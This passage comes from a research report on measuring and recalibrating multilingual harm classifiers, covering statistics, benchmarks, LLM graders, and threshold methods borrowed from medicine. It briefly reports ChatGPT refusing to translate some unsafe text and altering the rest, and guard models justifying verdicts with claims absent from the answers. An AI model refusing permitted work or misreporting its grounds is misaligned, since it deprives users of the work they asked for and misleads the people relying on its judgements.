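or 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, which gives 9.2 points. Four times as many cases halve the gap, and adding more languages widens it.

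The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around such a figure, fails for a maximum minus a minimum. It repeatedly resamples the cases within each language and recalculates the gap. The gap can't be negative, and in the simulations the nominal 95% interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The analyst pools the outcomes from all languages, reassigns them at random so that each language keeps its number of cases, and records the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows what gaps would arise by chance if the classifier treated all languages equally. The p-value is the share of repeats with a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the eleven-language test, PolyGuard's gap in how often it flagged harmless sentences was 12.3 points,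 compared with 12.6 expected by chance. Its gap in how often it missed implicit hate was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance.

The shuffle has to keep related cases together. That test had so few templates for implicit hate that the expected gap was about 1.7 times what independent sentences would give. On a real platform, the analyst should shuffle by author, keeping each author's posts together.

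The permutation test shows only whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, not its true size. The language with the worst measured error rate ranks last partly because of an unlucky sample. Under the protocol, evaluators report that language's error rate with its own interval. A second sample from the same language would give a better estimate, because the first sample's bad luck would probably not repeat.

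An alternative is to use all the languages and estimate how much their true error rates vary. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that many common measures of group disparity are biased estimates, and proposes a corrected estimate of the variance between groups. On one real dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant were not after the correction.

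Sabadin and colleagues also calculated that, with a usual error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. When the test measures miss rates, all of these cases must be harmful messages. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, testing ten languages would require 400,000 random messages to detect a 10-point difference and 1.6 million to detect a 5-point difference, so few deployers could do this without sampling by score.

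False-positive rates are easier to compare because harmless messages are plentiful, but these rates may be far below 10% on ordinary traffic. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate with the same 80% chance requires about 2,300 harmless messages in each group, according to a standard formula for comparing two groups.

### Translated and natively written test sets

A ready-made test set costs much less than any of this. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers wrote eight of the 37 from scratch. Two are entirely translated from English, two are entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mix methods.

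Translation introduces errors that a deployer could mistake for the classifier's. LinguaSafe, a benchmark, found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Another team found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered some of the rest. If a threat becomes harmless in translation but keeps its "harmful" label, a classifier that correctly passes it is scored as having missed harmful text.

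The label can also become wrong even when the translation is good. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the joint test of chatbots mentioned earlier, which government AI safety institutes and similar bodies ran. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and by their culture. One prompt was supposed to test for copyright violations with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

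Translations also tend to be more formal than what people type. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, which found that chatbots that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

Natively written sets avoid many of these problems but can be unrepresentative or too small. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. AfriHate covers 15 African languages and took more than 20 institutions to build, yet it has fewer than 200 hate speech examples in some languages, too few to reliably detect even a 10-point shortfall.

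Scores on separate native sets are also hard to compare. In one competition, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English, but the Bodo examples were easier and their annotators agreed with each other more. A well-checked translated set keeps the content roughly constant across languages, so it is better for testing whether a classifier handles one language worse than another, while a native set is better for testing whether it recognises the ways people threaten and insult each other in that language.

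Neither kind is likely to show how much harmless speech the classifier will block. By Mustafa and Wu's count, only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure errors on harmless text, and 18 make no allowance for dialect or mixed language. These counts are approximate because one author did most of the scoring and agreed only moderately with the other on a shared sample. The gap can hide large errors. In one study Mustafa and Wu cite, a filter that blocked statistically unusual text stopped 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages.

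### Language models as graders

When native speakers are scarce, a deployer may be tempted to let a language model label the sample. Researchers often do this to grade chatbot answers, and they usually measure its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

When harm is rare, raw agreement between graders is misleading in the same way as plain accuracy. A grader that called every message harmless would agree with an accurate grader on most messages, but the kappa between them would be 0.

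Vij and colleagues had a language model grade the answers of two chatbots in ten languages, then had people check the grades. The people disagreed with the model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on at most 5% in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay. So the problem also occurs in languages with plenty of data. The Cantonese figure may be low partly because that test left out attempts to trick the chatbots, which caused the most disagreement in other languages. Disagreement was most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the model often accepted.

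Newer graders can do much better on a simpler question. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues had a model label whether chatbots refused requests, and one native speaker per language reviewed 320 of its labels. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but 0.56 in Telugu. The reviewers could see the model's label, so the true agreement may be lower.

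The Telugu result is a reason not to use a second model as the check. Two models agreed closely in every language (kappa of at least 0.86), including Telugu, where the native speaker often disagreed with the first model. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the problem may be narrow, but comparing the two models would not have revealed it.

Judging harm is harder than spotting a refusal. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's safety labels agreed with those of bilingual annotators in South Asian languages at an average kappa of about 0.64. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o to label chatbot answers in Igbo and Swahili, and the model labelled more of them harmful after they were translated into English. This suggests that GPT-4o missed harm in the originals, but the study had no human labels in those two languages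 to confirm it.

A model's consistency across languages also depends on the type of harm it is judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers in six languages. The models were fairly consistent across languages on violence and other obvious harms, but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One model's safety verdicts on such advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but because it called nearly everything safe, its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

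*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) reports an average kappa of about 0.3 between the same model's verdicts in different languages. The models graded only correct answers, so most verdicts should have been identical, and kappa can then be very low even when the verdicts rarely differ. One model approved 97.7% of the answers in a question-answering test and still had a kappa of 0.14. The tasks were ones such as translation and summarization, and all five models are now old, so I would put little weight on the 0.3.

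Researchers often don't check a model's grades against human labels where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as graders. Eight had no comparison with human or reference labels, and three of those eight graded text in low-resource languages. Another paper built a grader for five languages but compared its grades with people's only in English.

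Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbot answers. Harm is rare in users' messages, so even a good grader can give a misleading estimate. In the earlier example, 200 of 40,000 random messages are harmful. If the filter catches 160 of them, its true sensitivity is 80%. A grader that recognises all 200 but wrongly labels 2% of the harmless messages as harmful adds 796 false cases. If the filter flags 5% of those, about 40, its measured sensitivity is only 200 / 996, or 20%. The grader can also make the filter look better than it is if both are built on similar language models, because they may miss the same threats.

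A safer use for the grader is to help choose which messages people label. Staff can group messages into bands by both the grader's score and the filter's, sample from every band, and weight the results as before. Native speakers still supply every label, so a grader that scores Swahili messages poorly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

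## Adjusting a classifier with local data

A deployer that has labelled a sample of its own messages can use the labels to repair the classifier as well as to test it. Repairs range from changing the threshold to replacing the model. Repairs that change more of the model can fix more kinds of error, but they need more examples of harmful messages.

| Repair | Local data it needs | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
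|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Harmless messages to control the false-positive rate, harmful ones to control the miss rate | A bad balance between the two errors | Misleading scores, poor ranking |
| Shift all scores (intercept) | A random sample with roughly 100 harmful messages | Scores that are too high or too low overall | Scores that are too extreme, poor ranking |
| Shift and rescale (intercept and slope) | The same, with harmful messages at both high and low scores | Overconfidence as well | Poor ranking |
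| Retrain on local labels | Hundreds of harmful messages, plus a separate sample for testing | Poor ranking | Labels that don't reflect local judgement |
| Build a local model | The most labels, from people who know the community | Slang and rules the vendor never considered | A shortage of local data |

The numbers are rough guides based on the medical studies below.

### Moving the threshold

Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair, and a deployer can do part of it without any harmful examples, because the false-positive rate depends only on harmless messages. To set that rate to 1%, the deployer scores a few thousand harmless messages and puts the threshold where the top 1% of their scores begin.

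Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this repair on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model but kept the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have missed these increases.

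Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This experiment changed the model but kept the same prompts. When the users change, the threshold has to be reset on harmless messages from the new users.

After this reset, the deployer still needs harmful examples to measure how much harm the classifier misses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that one or two labelled examples of each class in a low-resource language often improved a threshold borrowed from languages with more data. This mostly shows how bad a borrowed threshold can be. The result is an average over several languages, and a threshold based on four messages will vary a lot depending on which messages are chosen.

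### Shifting and rescaling the scores

A new threshold leaves the scores themselves misleading. This matters if the deployer wants to block messages above a certain probability of harm. Two standard repairs from medical statistics correct the scores. Write s for the vendor's score and logit(s) for the logarithm of its odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The corrected probability p then satisfies

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + b \times \text{logit}(s)$$

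Intercept recalibration keeps the slope b at 1 and estimates only the intercept a, which multiplies every message's odds of being harmful by the same factor. Logistic recalibration estimates both a and b, and a slope below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. For both methods, the deployer fits a logistic regression to the local labels, with the vendor's score as the only input. The prior-odds correction also shifts the intercept, but the deployer calculates a from two base rates instead of estimating it from labelled messages.

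Suppose a forum's staff label 10,000 random messages and find that 327 are harmful. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the classifier has only five possible scores.

| Vendor's score | Messages | Harmful | Actual rate | After shifting | After shifting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 96 | 19% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 3.5% | 6% |
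| 0.1 | 3,000 | 50 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 5,300 | 21 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The vendor's scores add up to about 1,500 harmful messages, more than four times the real number. The best single shift multiplies the odds by 0.036 (a = −3.32). This makes the total correct, but the highest scores are still too high and the lowest too low. Estimating both a and b gives a = −2.76 and b = 0.6, and the scores then match the actual rates.

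Suppose the forum's staff want to block messages that are at least 40% likely to be harmful. Using the corrected scores, they would block only the first group. If they treated the vendor's scores as probabilities, they would block the first three groups, 1,700 messages in all, and 85% of those would be harmless.

Both repairs, like the prior-odds correction, leave the AUC unchanged at 0.88. A threshold on the original scores could reproduce any decision based on the corrected ones, but the staff would not know which threshold to pick.

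### Why no threshold rescues a poor ranking

If harmful and harmless messages have the same distribution of scores, the AUC is 0.5 and every threshold flags equal shares of both. Precision then equals the base rate, as it would if the deployer flagged messages at random. The guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested were close to this in romanised Hindi, with an AUC of 0.54.

The next table compares a classifier like that with one whose AUC is 0.88. The comparison assumes the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width.

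| Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught, AUC 0.88 | Harmful messages caught, AUC 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 51% | 7% |
| 20% | 79% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 56% |

A deployer using the weaker classifier would have to flag half of all harmless messages to catch just over half of the harmful ones.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes for harmful combinations of images and text after moving them from one benchmark to another. Resetting the thresholds on harmless examples put the false-positive rate near its 5% target in all 16 configurations, but average sensitivity was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Even the best possible threshold, chosen with the test labels, gave no more than 14.8%. Probes trained on the new benchmark reached 34.4% to 88.9%.

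A deployer that checked only the false-positive rate would have thought the repair had worked. Two benchmarks may differ more than two groups of users do, so these losses can't be used to predict those of a chat app, but the same limit on what a threshold can do applies there.

### How many labels retraining needs

If a classifier ranks local examples poorly, the deployer has to change the model. Retraining adjusts the model's parameters to fit local labels, much as hospitals tuned the second sepsis model on their own records. Retraining on too few harmful examples can make the ranking worse.

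Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, using five national surveys of American high-school students. Their score used 14 answers about topics such as bullying, sadness, alcohol and sleep to estimate the chance that a student had attempted suicide in the past year. They trained it on the 2015 survey and applied it unchanged to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys.

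The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2017, the actual number of attempts was 83% of the predicted number.

A prior-odds correction would have made two of these errors worse. Attempts were more common in 2019 and 2023 than in 2015, so the correction would have raised scores that were already too high. By 2023, changes in the students' answers alone had raised the average predicted risk by 1.9 percentage points, while reported attempts had risen by only 0.9 points. An intercept estimated from new labels corrects for both changes.

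Ma and colleagues then compared three repairs, using 250 to 4,000 labelled students from each later survey and repeating each comparison 50 times. With 250 labels, refitting the whole model lowered the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. These samples typically contained only 19 to 27 attempts, too few to re-estimate the weights of 14 answers reliably. Shifting the scores gave a higher AUC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

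With 1,000 labels, the refitted classifier still ranked students slightly worse. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each repair produced close calibration, which Ma and colleagues defined as an intercept within 0.1 of zero and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Survey | Typical attempts among 1,000 labels | Shift | Shift and rescale | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
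| 2019 | 101 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 114 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 103 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The simplest repair did best because the slope was already close to 1 in every survey, so re-estimating it only added noise. A badly overconfident classifier, like the one in the forum example, would probably benefit from rescaling. With 2,000 labels, shifting the scores gave close calibration in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

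The 2021 result is a reason to check a score's calibration before updating it. The original score was already well calibrated that year, and updating it with small samples mainly made its calibration less reliable. Newer training data didn't reliably help either. Of three models, each trained on the survey just before the one used to test it, only one was closely calibrated.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on purely local models in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*. They tested a model that predicts whether COPD patients will die within five years. For North East England they had 235 recent patients, about a quarter of whom died. A model built only on those patients had an AUC of 0.727 and a calibration slope of 0.29, so its predictions were far too extreme. The existing model, trained on patients from other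 regions, had an AUC of 0.786.

With 10,907 recent patients from across England, a new model ranked patients about as well as the old one. In London the old model predicted that 75% of patients would survive, and 81% did. Shifting its predictions removed nearly all of that error.

For rare harms, the number of harmful examples matters more than the total number of labels. About one student in ten reported a suicide attempt, but if only 0.5% of a platform's messages are harmful, a random sample of 250 will include only one or two harmful messages. Staff can add harmful messages from user reports or old moderation decisions to the training data, but then they have to recalibrate the classifier's scores on a random or properly weighted sample.

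These medical models are simpler than safety classifiers, so 27 examples is not a universal minimum. A guard model starts with a lot of knowledge about language, and retraining may only have to change how the model uses it. The gain can be large, as it was when Kabir and colleagues trained their classifier on romanised Bangla, though they used far more than 27 labelled examples.

### Tuberculosis screening, where local thresholds are routine advice

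Setting thresholds locally is most developed in tuberculosis screening. Software scores a chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and people who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, based on evidence it rated as low-certainty. In 2025 it reported that six products met its standards. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the WHO has never set a universal threshold.

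WHO wants each tuberculosis screening programme to choose its own threshold. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A programme decides what sensitivity it needs, finds the threshold that reaches it on local data, and confirms the result in a short study of routine patients. It checks the threshold again after any substantial software update.

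#### Twelve products in South Africa

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran 12 commercial products on the X-rays of 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The table covers five of the better products.

| Product | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at the middle of the scale |
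|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 68% | 80% |
| Nexus | 0.48 | 67% | 89% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.23 | 63% | 86% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62% | 81% |
| CAD4TB | 3 out of 100 | 56% | 64% |

In an earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a threshold of 50 gave 90% sensitivity. In the South African sample, a programme using that threshold would have missed 36% of the cases instead of 10%.

Changing the threshold could not make every product perform well. RADIFY detected 43% of tuberculosis cases at the threshold where it correctly cleared 71% of people without the disease. At a threshold of 0.02, it detected 83% of cases but cleared only 33% of people without the disease.

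Everyone in the sample had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so these thresholds may be wrong for a programme that screens the general public. Software updates can also make a threshold obsolete. Chen and colleagues describe a new version of Lunit that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

#### Manila

The WHO method requires a research study that many programmes can't afford. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Médecins Sans Frontières used with CAD4TB in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

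Before the software arrived, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a laboratory test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same share of people. The team chose 25 to catch a few more cases.

The laboratory could test about 30 people a day, and the X-ray truck screened up to 87, so the team could refer at most 35% of the people it screened. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The team had data on only 88 people, and the excess could easily have been chance, but the change was easy to reverse. At 28, referrals stayed between 32% and 34% for months.

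After eight months, the team found that only seven of the 473 people who had scored between 28 and 31 and given a sample had tuberculosis. The team then raised the threshold to 32. Over those eight months, a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed those seven cases out of 340. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%.

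These percentages cover only cases found at scores of 28 or more. People who scored lower were tested only if they had symptoms or a clinician was worried, so the programme's real sensitivity is unknown. In a larger study in Uganda, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people with qXR but didn't test anyone who scored below 0.1. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software's sensitivity was 79% if 0.1% of those untested people had tuberculosis, and 66% if 0.3% did.

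A moderation team could copy the Manila method by setting the threshold to flag the share of messages its moderators can review, then checking how often flags just above the threshold are correct. It would also need to label a sample of unflagged messages, which the Manila team did not do systematically with low-scoring patients.

### What developers of harm classifiers have tried

#### Recalibrating guard models

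Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found most of them overconfident. Each model's average calibration error on user prompts was between 14% and 29%. They tried three repairs that leave the model unchanged, each corresponding to part of the recalibration formula.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant T, which is the same as setting the slope to 1/T and the intercept to zero. It makes an overconfident model less confident but never moves a score across 0.5. It lowered the average error on chatbot replies for eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but made little difference on prompts for most models. Liu and colleagues estimated T on one small dataset and reused it on all the others, so a deployer with its own labels might do better.

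Contextual calibration needs no labels. The deployer gives the model a blank message, treats any departure from an even split between "safe" and "unsafe" as bias, and corrects for it. The correction is in effect an intercept shift, and it can be very large. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies every prompt's odds of being unsafe by about 200. WildGuard's error fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on a test set of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless.

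Batch calibration adjusts scores using the average score of a batch of unlabelled messages instead of the score of a blank message. It seems a bad choice for ordinary traffic. If the average score is 2% because harm really is rare, the method treats the imbalance as bias and multiplies the odds by 49. A message with a 5% chance of being harmful would then score 72%. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in base rates explain the method's poor results in their tests.

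#### Building a local classifier

Singapore's government technology agency built a classifier, LionGuard, for Singlish. *LionGuard* (2024) lists six Singlish texts on which filters disagreed. LionGuard caught one that used the name of Singapore's trade agreement with India as a slur, while OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Llama Guard all missed it. But LionGuard missed "That calls for a celebration with one scum less in this world", which Perspective caught. LionGuard's developers chose these examples, so they don't show how often either kind of mistake happens, but they suggest that a classifier trained on local data can still miss abuse in ordinary English.

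*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a design that requires less training. An existing multilingual model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the developers train only a small classifier on top. Because the existing model already processes the language, local labels are needed only to train the classifier to identify harmful texts. On 17 Singaporean and general English datasets, LionGuard 2 had higher F1 scores than the commercial and open systems its developers compared it with. Those tests predate Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which both did well on Singaporean text in later tests, so a small local model may no longer have a clear lead.

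A regional model still needs a good threshold. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard model for Southeast Asia gave scores that matched people's severity ratings more closely than scores from Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did. But the scores for neighbouring severity levels still overlapped enough to limit how well a threshold could separate them.

#### Letting communities choose

Wikipedia's volunteers have chosen thresholds for related models. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, introduced ORES, a service that estimated whether an edit had damaged an article. Volunteers labelled edits from their own language edition, and developers used those labels to train a separate model for each edition.

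The right threshold depended on how flagged edits were handled. A bot that undoes edits automatically needs high precision, while volunteers who check recent edits by hand can accept more false alarms to catch more damage. ORES let tool developers request a threshold by specifying the result they wanted, such as catching the most damage while keeping precision at 90%. A vendor of safety classifiers could offer the same option, provided it calculated the results from each deployer's own labels. Wikipedia has an easier task than a chat platform, though, because old edits stay public and volunteers can find and undo damage that the model missed.

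#### Guard models that read a policy

If a guard model accepts a custom policy, a deployer can change what counts as harmful without retraining the model. This is the most direct response to concept shift, but the deployer has to rely on the model to apply the policy consistently.

Mozilla.ai tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, and had them translated into Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions. Three guard models then judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

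FlowJudge and Glider score answers on five-point scales, while the third guard, based on GPT-5-nano, only passes or fails them. The table shows how many of each chatbot's 60 answers had their score change by at least two points, or their result switch between pass and fail, when only the policy's language changed.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
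| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | 6 | 8 | 13 |

FlowJudge looks the most reliable, but it gave nearly every answer a high score, which left little room for inconsistency. It was also more lenient than a human rater fluent in Farsi, especially on Farsi answers.

Glider's average scores were closer to the human rater's with the English policy in five of six comparisons, but an English policy was not always the better choice. GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, while the human rater failed none. Some guards also justified their scores with statements that did not appear in the answers.

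The test used one human rater, and Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of the changes in their verdicts may be random. All three guards are also small or old by current standards. A deployer can still easily copy the method before labeling any data, by translating its policy, running the same messages through the guard with each version, and counting the verdicts that change.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

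If a classifier makes different errors for different groups, a deployer can set a separate threshold for each group. This helps most when one group's scores are consistently too high, as the toxicity scorer's Portuguese scores were compared with its French scores.

In Uganda, Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds by age and sex, but the gain was small. For each group, they looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive.

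| Group | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

These thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 that gave the same specificity. The difference was roughly six people and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). With thresholds set at a 1% chance of a positive test, the gain was 1.6 points and not significant. Setting separate thresholds by age alone did not consistently help. Sung and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to exaggerate gains.

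A separate threshold also can't fix poor ranking within a group. In South Africa, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 to catch 90% of cases among people who had never had tuberculosis, and 0.34 among those who had. Even with its own threshold, the second group had a specificity of only 33%, compared with 66% in the first, probably because old scars look like active disease. Raising the threshold would spare more healthy people a test but miss more people whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing these patients' new X-rays with their old ones, which gives the X-ray reader new information.

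The two studies also equalized different things across groups. The Ugandan thresholds gave each group about the same chance of disease at the cut-off, while the South African ones gave each group the same sensitivity. As shown earlier, a deployer generally can't have both when base rates differ. Under the Ugandan rule, a 30-year-old man with a score of 0.6 would be tested, but a 50-year-old woman with the same score would not. That may be acceptable when tests are scarce and the reason for the difference is medical. A platform would find it harder to justify deleting one user's message while publishing the same words from another.

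The law can also limit these adjustments. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act doesn't cover content moderation, but it shows that a legislature may treat group thresholds as discrimination even when they are meant to correct it. In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. A platform that estimated its users' ethnicity to treat them more fairly would need to qualify for an exception.

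Each extra group also needs its own labelled sample, and the smallest groups will have the least reliable thresholds. People belong to several groups at once, so a platform that sets thresholds by language, age and dialect will soon have hardly any harmful examples for some combinations.

Clinics can ask for a patient's age and sex, but a platform usually has to guess a user's group from what they write. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are in a dialect that the classifier over-flags, and the platform raises the flagging threshold for messages that a dialect detector tags. The detector recognises 80% of the dialect messages and wrongly tags 5% of the rest. It therefore tags 1,250 messages, 450 of which aren't in the dialect, while 200 dialect messages still face the old threshold. Abusers can also imitate the dialect to get the higher threshold.

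Adjusting by language is the easiest to defend, because the platform can usually detect the language from the message itself, without inferring anything about the writer's ethnicity. Messages that mix languages still need a separate check.

If choosing a threshold would require guessing someone's identity, the platform may do better to give the classifier more relevant information. Chen and colleagues cite a study that combined the tuberculosis score with age, sex, HIV status and past tuberculosis. At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose by about five percentage points, although nobody has yet tested that model in a new population. A chat platform could include whether the recipient has sent friendly replies before, which might help the classifier distinguish banter from abuse without using either person's ethnicity.

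## What standards and laws require to be reported by subgroup

Deployers would have less testing to do if vendors published error rates for each group of people their classifiers are used on. Medical researchers have detailed guidelines for this kind of reporting, and European law requires the largest platforms to do some of it. But these guidelines and laws require very little of companies that sell ordinary safety classifiers.

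### Medical reporting guidelines

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it describe where their training and test data came from and how well those data represent the intended patients. They report calibration as well as ranking, and give performance with confidence intervals both overall and for important subgroups.

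Another item requires authors to describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who decided the outcome, if deciding it takes judgement. This would be especially useful for harm labels. Under this rule, a vendor that hired only American annotators would have to disclose that.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge the study itself, because a paper can follow the whole checklist and still describe a bad study. Its questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, with separate sets for how researchers built a model and how they tested it.

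Under the STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), people who publish a health dataset should document which groups it includes, which are missing and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. People who use the dataset should identify the groups most at risk of harm and compare the model's performance across them.

The study of Epic's second sepsis model in four health systems followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. Wong and colleagues published calibration plots for each system and a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For each group, they reported the sepsis rate, the median and spread of the scores, and the AUC. They found that performance closely tracked the group's sepsis rate.

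The audit did not include sensitivity by group at the alert threshold, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether a shared threshold misses a larger share of cases in some groups than in others.

Most papers report much less. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) checked 152 papers against the original TRIPOD checklist, and the median paper met about 39% of the items. That review predates TRIPOD+AI, so it can't show whether the new version has helped. The original checklist already included calibration, but few of the suicide and self-harm models described earlier had calibration results.

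The United States put some of these items into regulation. A federal rule from December 2023 required developers of certified health record software to give hospitals information about the prediction tools they supply, including any external validation and any measures of fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement, so a hospital that wants this information is safer requiring it in the contract than relying on the rule.

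### Accuracy by language under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months, and Article 42 requires them to break down their accuracy figures by official language.

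A large platform must publish accuracy figures for its filter by language, even if another company built the filter. A smaller service must publish accuracy figures too, but doesn't have to break them down by language.

Platforms used to choose their own formats for transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A common template took effect on July 1, 2025, and the first reports to use it, covering the second half of 2025, came out in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents the template as a way for researchers, journalists and citizens to compare platforms.

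*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, May 2026) examines the first reports from eight social media platforms. The Act's reporting template calls for accuracy, precision and recall for each of the 24 official EU languages. Only Facebook and Instagram reported them for every language. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave only overall figures.

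The audit's main analysis counts LinkedIn among the four platforms that reported by language, but its separate assessment of LinkedIn criticises the company for reporting by country. The count of four is therefore uncertain.

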